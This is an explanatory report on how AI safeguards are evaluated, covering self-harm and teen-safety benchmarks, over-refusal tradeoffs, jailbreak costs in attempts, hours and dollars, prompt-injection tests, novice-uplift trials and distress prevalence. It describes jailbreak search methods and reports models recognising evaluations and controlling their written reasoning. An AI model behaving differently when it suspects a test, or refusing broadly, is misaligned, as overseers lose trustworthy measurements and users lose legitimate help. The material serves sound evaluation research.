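GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship when it came out, but in the long simulations it did worse on self-harm than every other model in the table, including the cheaper Terra. It scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 in those simulations, although it had scored higher (0.945 against 0.917) on the Production Benchmark for self-harm, which grades a single reply. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but someone who saw only the single-reply test would have concluded that the new model was safer for people at risk of self-harm.

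Even 0.856 can be too reassuring, because it is a rate per reply and a person in crisis has a whole conversation. Suppose each conversation contains ten replies. If failures are independent, 79% of conversations will include at least one reply that breaks the rules. If the failures all occur in the same conversations, only about 14% of conversations will be affected, but every reply in them will break the rules. The average is the same in both cases, though they call for different repairs.

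Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no statistically significant change from their predecessors, so their users may have gained little from the flagship's improvement.

Most such tests concern emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark meant to cover more ordinary conversations, such as those about everyday stress, a difficult relationship or a friend who needs support. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. Testing ordinary conversations matters because a model that answered every sad message with a crisis hotline number would rarely break a safety policy but would be useless to someone who had just argued with their sister. By October 2026, OpenAI was reporting results on this benchmark alongside those from simulated crises in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026),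 its safety report on updated versions of its cheaper models.

### Tests for users under 18

OpenAI's stricter rules for minors include bans on romantic roleplay and on the model presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. Separate tests, also hard-case evaluations, measure how well the model follows these rules in six areas: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, self-harm, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

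Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and challenges. GPT-6 Sol also improved in all six. GPT-6 Luna improved in five, and its decline on self-harm was not statistically significant.

OpenAI ran these tests with the protections for minors switched on. In real use, the system has to identify the user as a minor first. Suppose it identifies 80% of teenagers correctly, and in some difficult kind of conversation it gives a bad answer 5% of the time with the protections and 20% without them. The overall failure rate for teenagers in those conversations is then 8%. Half of the bad answers go to the fifth of teenagers whom the system misclassified as adults, and improving the model's behavior toward recognized minors would not help that group.

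### Researchers who pose as users

Outside researchers can apply their own standards and test the product as a teenager or a person in crisis would encounter it. McBain and colleagues (2025) at the research organization RAND had 13 clinical experts sort 30 hypothetical questions about suicide into five levels of risk. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini each question 100 times, for 9,000 replies in total, and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly or declined, for instance by referring the person to a hotline.

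None of the three chatbots answered any of the questions that the experts had rated highest in risk. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions rated lowest. Between these extremes, the rate of direct answers didn't vary meaningfully with the level of risk. Gemini was much less likely than the other two to answer directly. Repeating the questions is a strength of the study, since a chatbot can refuse a question once and answer it the next time. The main weakness is that the method doesn't separate harmful direct answers from helpful ones. A careful reply to a high-risk question may be better for the person than a bare phone number.

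For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and wrote 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. They classified the content of 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT replies as harmful. Because they wrote the prompts to seek harmful content, this figure, like OpenAI's hard-case scores, doesn't estimate what teenagers usually get from ChatGPT. It does show that a teenager who asked such questions at the time had a good chance of getting an answer the group considered harmful. The models in both 2025 studies are now old, so their rates shouldn't be applied to current products.

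Criticism has continued with later products. In October, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media had tested OpenAI's service for teenagers extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported Astra's gains in all six of its own areas. Both results can be right, because a model can improve on its predecessor in every area and still fall short of a child safety group's standard. The group's verdict can't be converted into a failure rate, and the two organizations may disagree about what counts as a failure.

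Neither kind of test can show whether a bad answer hurts anyone. The researcher who receives dangerous dieting advice doesn't follow it, and a simulated user can't be harmed. In the expected-harm formula, these tests provide evidence about b, the chance that the safeguard fails, but not about e, the chance that a failure causes harm. They may also rank failures incorrectly. A graphic answer that appalls a grader might have no effect on most readers, while months of mild encouragement to avoid other people could do real damage even if no single reply looks terrible.

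### Measuring false refusals

Developers measure false refusals with harmless questions that sound alarming, because few models refuse questions that are obviously harmless. The resulting rate therefore has the same limitation as a hard-case score, and will usually be higher than the false refusal rate in everyday use.

OpenAI plots safety on harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. A new model is a Pareto improvement if it does better on at least one measure and no worse on the other. In Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.5 handled more of the dangerous requests well than Opus 4.1 did, but it refused 0.075% of the harmless ones, while Opus 4.1 refused none. Haiku 4.5 did better than Opus 4.5 on both measures, scoring 99.3% on the dangerous requests and refusing none of the harmless ones.

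OpenAI reports that all its GPT-6 models are Pareto improvements over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, but its biology tests show that this isn't true of every subject.

| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Dual-use requests handled safely | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.917 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.943 | 0.911 | 0.989 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.978 |
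| GPT-6 Sol | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.964 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.985 | 0.962 | 0.958 |

Dual-use requests are those whose answers could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Astra is better than GPT-5.5 Thinking in every column. It is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol but refuses twice as many harmless requests (2.2% versus 1.1%). GPT-6 Luna refuses nearly four times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that some of Luna's good scores against jailbreaks may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

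Whether Astra's tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous requests are. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 biology requests are severe and the rest are harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol would give about 5.7 unsafe answers and Astra 0.2, but Astra would refuse about 1,100 more harmless requests than Sol, or 200 for each unsafe answer it prevented. Most people would accept that if the unsafe answer could help someone cause an epidemic, but they might not if it only repeated a textbook. If severe requests were ten times as common, Astra would refuse only about 20 more harmless requests for each unsafe answer it prevented.

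These rates leave out some of what users experience. OpenAI's overall chart counts excessive or judgmental caveats as well as refusals, but a test of the model alone can't count legitimate requests that an outside filter blocks. The safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI expected them to inconvenience legitimate users too, and gave people an easy way to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. A security engineer could have to do that several times a day even if the main model rarely refused.

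### When a model recognizes a test

All of these results depend on a model treating a test the way it treats a real user. OpenAI gave its models replayed versions of its employees' coding tasks and checked their written reasoning for signs that they thought they were being evaluated. It found such signs in 8.83% of Astra's attempts, 4.76% of GPT-6 Sol's and 2.56% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 0.75% in the original work. Conversations about distress may give models different clues than coding tasks do, so these percentages may not apply to them.

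Suspicion of a test doesn't always change the result. GPT-6 Sol committed 36% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks, and the reduction was still about 37% when OpenAI left out every task in which any of the three models had written that it suspected a test. But this check misses suspicion that a model doesn't write down, and newer models have more control over what they write. When OpenAI told models to reason in a particular way, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases at one typical length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So when Astra doesn't mention a test, that is weaker evidence that it hasn't recognized one than it would be for GPT-5.6 Sol.

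Models may easily spot conversations written for a test. A user who says they are 13 and then immediately asks for something plainly dangerous doesn't sound much like a real 13-year-old. A model that noticed might be more careful than usual, which would make its score too high, or less careful because it believed nobody could get hurt. Replaying real conversations makes the test more realistic, but in OpenAI's ChatGPT forecasts the new model writes only the last reply. That method can't test how the new model would handle a crisis that develops over many replies, so for long conversations developers still depend on simulated users, which a model may recognize more easily.

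## Tests by attackers: attempts, hours, dollars and novice success

Simulated users show how a model treats people who aren't trying to bypass its safeguards. To test it against people who are, evaluators attack the model themselves, hire others to do so, or automate the attacks. The discovery of a jailbreak reveals very little on its own, though it usually gets the most attention. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so a yes-or-no test would have given all of them the same result.

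A failure to find a jailbreak can be just as hard to interpret. Four private organizations attacked GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, and none found a jailbreak that unlocked prohibited help and left the model competent enough to be useful. OpenAI's automated searches did find new jailbreaks that elicited help writing software exploits, which the company then worked to block. The outside testers could see which safeguards had stopped them, but OpenAI's searches also had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, so the results depended partly on the information available to the attackers.

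Evaluators increasingly try to measure how many attempts, hours of expert work or dollars an attacker needs to jailbreak a model. A few have also watched people without expertise attempt jailbreaks.

### Attempts

The kind of test that takes the least effort tries each attack once. The fixed set of adversarial prompts on which GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly in biology also covers violence and cybersecurity. The table shows what percentage of those prompts each model refused without its outer filters.

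| Model | Moderate violence | Severe violence | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 22.3% | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.6% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.7% | 98.3% | 91.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 89.5% | 90.5% | 79.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.0% | 89.3% | 87.5% |

The confidence intervals extend up to about five points either way, so Astra's gains are far too large to be due to chance. Each column uses different prompts, so the table is a poor guide to which subject is best protected. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on cybersecurity than on biology, while Astra did better on biology. Perhaps the robustness training helped less with cybersecurity, or perhaps the attacker models wrote weaker cybersecurity prompts, which left less room for improvement. GPT-6 Luna beat the more capable GPT-6 Sol on cybersecurity, possibly because Luna refuses more requests of every kind.

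An attacker whose prompt fails can try another. OpenAI therefore runs a second test in which attackers converse with the model, read its answers and change their approach. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attempts the attacker is allowed.

If a model resists 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, so the model scores 37% under OpenAI's rule. Cutting the success rate per attempt to 0.1% lowers the attacker's chance within 100 attempts to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts raise it back to 63%. Software can send thousands of prompts a day, so this tenfold improvement may delay success by only a few hours unless the company notices and closes the account.

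Astra also did better than earlier models on this test. This is stronger evidence than the fixed prompts, because the attackers could adapt to Astra and OpenAI had not used those attackers to train it.

The 63% figure also holds only if every request is equally vulnerable. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of attempts. The first has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, while the second always fails on one request in 100 and never on the rest. After 100 attempts at every request, the first model has failed on about 63% of them and the second on only 1%. Repeating a request therefore helps an attacker against the first model, but an attacker who wants one particular answer from the second will probably never get it.

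Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks and evaluations, tested Astra against indirect prompt injection. In this kind of attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. The test used 1,810 attacks from competitions held in early 2026. Averaged over the scenarios, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

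If every scenario were equally vulnerable, Astra's 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt, and an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed about 45% of the time. If attacks always worked in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the rest, the rate would stay at 8.5% no matter how many attempts the attacker made. The actual pattern is presumably somewhere between these. OpenAI also charts the rates for one and ten attempts, and a curve that flattens early would suggest that the weakness is concentrated in a few scenarios rather than spread across all of them.

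The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect prompt injection, which average over individual attacks, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about 18-fold. The Gray Swan rate fell only about threefold. The two tests used different attacks, so neither figure is wrong, but reporting only the first would make a company's progress look much greater.

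Prompt injection also complicates the distinction between default behavior and resistance to attack, because a stranger's attack often takes money or data from an ordinary user who asked the agent to do something harmless. In the expected-harm formula, a safeguard against these attacks lowers b for ordinary users, even though evaluators test it with determined attackers.

### Hours

Counting attempts works well for automated attacks but less well for human experts, who may spend an afternoon thinking before sending anything. The UK AI Security Institute therefore reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak.

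The UK AI Security Institute's best-known comparison tested two leading models, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier model, and the attack worked on 98% of requests. Breaking the later model's safeguards took more than seven hours and a newly invented attack, which worked on 89%. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls the change a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

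The later model was probably harder to break, but the figure of 40 is unreliable because it comes from one reported time for each model, and search time depends partly on luck. If an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work, two searches against equally strong safeguards will differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time.

The two times also measure different work, because the seven hours include inventing an attack, while the 10 minutes cover only using one that someone else had invented. Inventing an attack on the earlier model might have taken much longer than 10 minutes.

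Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, calls time a "pretty rough metric". It is still good enough to show very large differences. On one model, the institute needed about 5 hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. This explains how a company can accurately report strong biological safeguards on the day of a release while people on social media post offensive answers from the same model.

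The differences between companies were also large. For biological misuse, one recent model took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, and another from a different provider took about 5 hours. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, took about 20 minutes. The institute found hardly any relation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack. In data from a public competition, a standard capability score accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into safeguards.

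A more recent result suggests that strong protection is not limited to biology. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. The six-hour figure predates several updates OpenAI made to the safeguards, and a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for the later GPT-5.6, often within hours.

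Safeguards may have kept improving even though these times levelled off at around six or seven hours, because the attacks have changed too. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, his team comes up with more sophisticated attacks. A model that lasts six hours against the team of 2026 may therefore be considerably stronger than one that lasted six hours against the team of 2025. To separate the effect of better safeguards from that of better attacks, the institute would have to rerun its current attacks on old models or its old attacks on current ones.

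### Dollars

If an expert charges $150 an hour, a seven-hour jailbreak costs about $1,050. FAR.AI's leaderboard instead prices a search that needs almost no expertise. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains how FAR.AI arrived at the prices given earlier.

The researchers assembled 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, most of them based on public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The researchers sent these to the models through the companies' developer interfaces, so the attacks had to get past any filters there as well as the models' training.

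Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three rounds. They first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If it worked on at least four of the eight in a domain, they tried it on 24 new requests there. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. FAR.AI calls a combination a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

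| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage, because the expert made only half as many combinations. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 1.8%. But the expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search. The two methods' success rates across models and domains were correlated at 0.93, so a developer can use cheap random tests to find where an expert is likely to succeed.

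The $58 is an average. FAR.AI divided what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of roughly $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop there. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who works through the combinations one at a time. The cost is then approximately

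price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination

This attacker tries each combination on eight requests and discards it if it works on fewer than half. Before relying on one that passes, the attacker tests it on about 100 requests to be reasonably sure that it works at least 75% of the time. The calculation also counts near-copies of one jailbreak for less than the same number of distinct jailbreaks, because an attacker is less likely to stumble on any of ten versions of one trick than on any of ten different tricks.

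For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, this attacker pays $206. One who skips the quick screening and fully tests every combination pays $954. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a simple average of only $24 for the same model and domain. These three reasonable methods produce prices that differ by a factor of 40, as large as the difference in hours that the UK government highlighted. All three rank the models in the same order, so the leaderboard is much better evidence of how the models compare, such as Grok 4.5 being easier to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro, than of what breaking either would cost a criminal. FAR.AI says these are not market prices, because the attacker needs FAR.AI's toolkit.

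The figure of more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol needs even more care because FAR.AI inferred it from failed attacks. When none of 1,000 random combinations works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations of that kind do. FAR.AI converts this limit into a minimum price of about $14,200. Testing more combinations without success would have raised the minimum with no change in the models. Grok 4.5 gets the same entry for biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak. That doesn't mean its biological safeguards are as good as Claude Fable 5's, because any model for which the search finds no universal jailbreak gets the same entry.

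The minimum also doesn't apply to other ways of attacking. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak, with or without expert guidance, although the UK institute had found one in six hours, which is $900 of work at $150 an hour. OpenAI had updated the safeguards after the institute's first success, so FAR.AI may have faced a stronger system. But FAR.AI also left out attacks that learn from the model's replies, because they cost too much to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so the leaderboard probably overstates robustness more for the models at the top than for those at the bottom.

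One measured part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used about 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computing for the model under attack. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that is about $300,000. This spending shows that OpenAI looked hard, but it isn't the price of breaking Astra. To estimate that price, we would need to know how many useful jailbreaks the search found, and OpenAI's searchers had inside information that made finding them easier.

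FAR.AI uses its attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if the developer has deployed reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found jailbreak of the listed kinds can reliably get detailed help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Failing the standard is more informative than passing it. Several developers already use publicly described defenses against these attacks, so a company whose model fails has left out available protection. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks that aren't on the list, and a developer could train against the list itself. FAR.AI plans to revise the list as attacks change.

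The standard can also expose a tradeoff that a biology test would miss. The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random search found more overall. Someone worried only about pandemics could therefore fairly call Grok 4.5 an improvement, but a bank's security team would have no reason to.

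### Who decides whether an attack worked

FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts, which produced too many replies for people to grade, so it used a small language model. The model scored each reply on how fully it complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A reply counted as a success only if it passed on all three. To check the model's scoring, members of FAR.AI's red team labeled 600 replies by hand. The model had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

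Those misses matter because of the 75% threshold. If the judge missed 23.6% of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach it. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so at that rate even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% and fail. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since the study found universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. Full, specific answers are probably easier for the judge to recognize as successes. Even so, the random search's failure to find universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of good safeguards than it appears.

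The human labels had errors too. People first marked five attacks on GPT-5.5 as successful that the judge had marked as failures, but reviewers who rechecked them without knowing the earlier verdicts decided that none had worked. Timm and colleagues rechecked only the 84 replies on which the judge and the people had disagreed, so the agreement rate, which rose from 86% to 89%, could not have fallen. The recheck also couldn't correct any replies that both had misread in the same way. The labeled replies came from Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the agreement rate doesn't measure how well the judge grades Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

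Even with a perfect judge, attack success rates from different tests would be hard to compare. A jailbreak that works on 70% of attempts at every request would score 97% in a test that allows three independent attempts per request. It would probably not count on FAR.AI's leaderboard, because 70% is below the 75% threshold.

The choice of requests also matters, because if a model may reasonably answer some of them, some of the test's "successful attacks" are just ordinary help. FAR.AI wrote half of its requests so that the information itself would be harmful, whatever reason the person gave for asking. Outside experts mostly agreed that it had succeeded in biology, nuclear and radiological threats, and cybersecurity, but they disagreed more about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures can have legitimate uses. When FAR.AI asked the models directly, they nearly always judged these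 requests harmful, and without a jailbreak they refused almost all of them, which partly answers the concern that some requests were legitimate.

For that check, the researchers sent each request ten times and counted it as answered if even one reply was harmful. Many tests take only one reply, which misses occasional failures. If a model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, a single sample misses the problem 90% of the time and ten samples miss it 35% of the time. A person can find such a failure by asking again, without a jailbreak or any skill. The UK AI Security Institute has seen models answer some malicious requests directly, even in categories their developers had tried to protect.

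### Successful jailbreaks with useless answers

A reply can look dangerous and still be wrong. FAR.AI's labelers weren't experts in weapons or hacking, and they judged whether a reply was specific enough for an expert to check, not whether it was correct, so detailed, confident instructions count as a success even if they are false. The UK institute similarly warns that the compliance measured in its jailbreak times may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show that the information is accurate or that a novice could use it.

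Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, an effect called the **jailbreak tax**. Timm and colleagues cite earlier research that found this effect and newer research in which it disappeared as models became more capable. A jailbreak barely lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's CyberGym score, which fits the newer research. The UK institute also says its universal jailbreaks get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The jailbreak tax may therefore be a good reason to doubt old success rates, but it gives current models little protection.

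OpenAI's private testers first check whether a jailbreak gets help that the rules prohibit, and then whether the jailbroken model can still do the work. In cybersecurity, the second check uses ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit development. When OpenAI tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks on Astra, none produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench.

Meeting this standard is much harder than producing a reply that a judge considers harmful. A reply that contains most of an exploit scores nothing, even though a skilled attacker might finish the job in an hour. A novice probably couldn't, and might not even notice which part was wrong. The value of a flawed answer therefore depends on the attacker's skill, which is one reason to test with people as well as benchmarks.

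### Can novices get past safeguards?

The UK institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one its expert used. That is plausible, but the institute timed only experts. FAR.AI's random search is a little closer to a test of a novice, because it draws on a toolkit without any information about which combinations work. Against Grok 4.5, about one combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak. A beginner with such a toolkit would need to know almost nothing about jailbreaks, but an expert would have to build the toolkit first.

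In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a study presented at the USENIX Security conference, Yu, Liu and colleagues had 92 people with varied backgrounds write jailbreaks by hand. The participants often succeeded, whatever their expertise in language models. The chatbots of that time didn't have the layers of filters that now surround a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result is mainly of historical interest. It shows that a safeguard can be so weak that an attacker's expertise makes little difference.

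*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest set. Those with the models were about four times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

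That last figure may overstate how often participants bypassed safeguards. Dual-use questions have legitimate answers, so a developer may have decided to allow many of them, and some participants may never have met a refusal. The figure also relies on participants' own reports rather than a count of how many refusals they met and how many they got past.

A novice who gets an answer from a model must still be able to use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of those who had only the internet. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks,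 but none of those differences was statistically significant.

The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, though less so than the headline result suggests. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed even a large effect. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in completion from 6% to 12%. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that access to a model multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have reduced novices' success or more than doubled it.

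The results of the two biology trials are consistent if the novices struggled mainly with laboratory work rather than with finding information. A novice might often get past a safeguard (high b in the expected-harm formula) and still be unable to do much with the answer (low e). Better models could raise e by helping novices notice and correct their mistakes in the laboratory.

Neither trial measured how often novices can defeat the safeguards of a late-2026 system such as GPT-6 Astra. To measure this, researchers could give novices a current model with all its safeguards on, let the company restrict or ban their accounts as usual, and count how many get accurate, prohibited help before they run out of time or accounts. Repeating the trial with the safeguards off would show how much of the difficulty comes from the safeguards rather than from the novices' lack of knowledge.

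## What usage records show about ordinary, vulnerable and malicious users

Tests can show how often a safeguard fails, but not how often users make risky requests, because the testers decide how many to include. To calculate expected harm, an evaluator also needs the number of people in each group and the share of them who make risky requests (N and q in the formula). That means estimating **prevalence**, how often a kind of conversation or failure occurs in actual use. AI companies hold most of the usage records, and they have published much more about users in distress than about attackers.

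### OpenAI's count of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which accompanied the October update to ChatGPT's default model, estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT emotionally, and some users belonged to more than one of these groups.

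ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculates that 0.15% of them is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. The yearly share could be much larger. If the same people showed suicidal intent every week, it would still be 0.15%, but if they were different people each week, it would be 7.8%.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
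|---|---|---|---|
| Users in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies in actual use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Hard-case score, August → October model | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The last three rows describe the same update, but their results differ partly because they use different earlier models and different conversations for comparison. OpenAI compared the October model with the August version of GPT-5, both in actual use and on the hard cases, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. Hard cases tend to exaggerate an improvement, yet failures on those for suicide and self-harm fell by only 61%, slightly less than in actual use. One possible reason is that the figure for actual use includes the effect of other safeguards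 that OpenAI introduced alongside the new model.

The results also depend on who graded the replies. OpenAI's automatic grader uses the same definitions of good behavior that the company used to train the model, so it may be more generous than an outside psychiatrist. OpenAI reports that the clinicians, who rated more than 1,800 replies, agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

Disagreement of that size can make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose every reply is either good or bad and each clinician misjudges 15% of them at random. Two clinicians will then agree about 75% of the time, close to what OpenAI found. If the true share of bad replies falls from 40% to 10%, a drop of 75%, the clinicians will report a fall from 43% to 22%, a drop of only 49%. The clinicians' lower figures are therefore compatible with a larger real improvement, though they don't prove one.

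We can't calculate from these percentages how many bad replies the update prevented, because OpenAI did not publish the failure rate in actual use before the update. In a billion messages, about 500,000 would contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A 65% reduction would prevent 32,500 bad replies if the August model mishandled 10% of those messages, and 3,250 if it mishandled 1%.

### What OpenAI published in 2026

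Platformer hoped for new figures within six months or a year. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and describes new tests with long simulated conversations, but gives no new prevalence figures. At the 2025 rates, 900 million users would include 1.35 million with signs of suicidal intent. Those rates may no longer hold, since OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

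The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol don't fill the gap because they estimate how many replies break OpenAI's rules, while the 2025 figures count users and messages that show signs of distress. The mental health forecast, about 0.02% of replies, is twice the share of messages that showed signs of psychosis or mania in 2025, so the two figures must cover different kinds of conversation.

In October 2026 OpenAI also released its first report on teenage users. Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and under 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about ordinary teenagers, but we can infer little from it about vulnerable ones, because 2% of a million teenage users is 20,000 people.

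According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI also said that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the conversation within five minutes. The company presents this as a sign that the reminders work, but we would need to know how many similar conversations pause or end that soon without a reminder.

On the same day, Common Sense Media reported that in tests with more than a dozen accounts, ChatGPT's service for teenagers often alerted parents late, or not at all, after conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests had probably finished before then. According to 凤凰网, Common Sense Media answered that it had linked some accounts for long enough and that none of them produced a timely alert. A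 dozen or so accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate. But if the system does miss such conversations, a count of alerts would understate how many teenagers are in trouble.

### Why rare events are hard to count

Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves a crisis, and that a detector flags 99% of those conversations (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity). In a million conversations, it flags 99 of the 100 that involve a crisis and 9,999 of the 999,900 that don't. About 1% of its 10,098 alarms are therefore correct.

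OpenAI makes the same point with a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The company accepts some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss more people who need help. That can be sensible when an alarm only makes the model more careful, but it would be a bad choice if every alarm led to a call to the police.

A company that simply reported the share of flagged conversations in this example would put prevalence at 1%, a hundred times too high. It can correct for the detector's errors:

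prevalence = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

Here the share flagged is 1.0098% and the false alarm rate is 1%, which gives the right answer of 0.01%. But if the company believes the rate is 0.99%, the formula gives 0.02%, so an error of 0.01 percentage points doubles the estimate. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include error rates for its detector, so outsiders can't judge how far off the 0.07% and 0.15% figures might be.

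Checking the flagged conversations a second time reduces false alarms. If the second check were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about half of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice, the mistakes are often related. For example, both checks could wrongly flag a novelist's suicide scene.

Reviewing flagged conversations also can't show which crises the detector missed. If it caught only half of the real crises, the other 50 would be among about 990,000 unflagged conversations, and a reviewer would have to read nearly 20,000 on average to find one. Few companies have the staff for that. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it already has to review.

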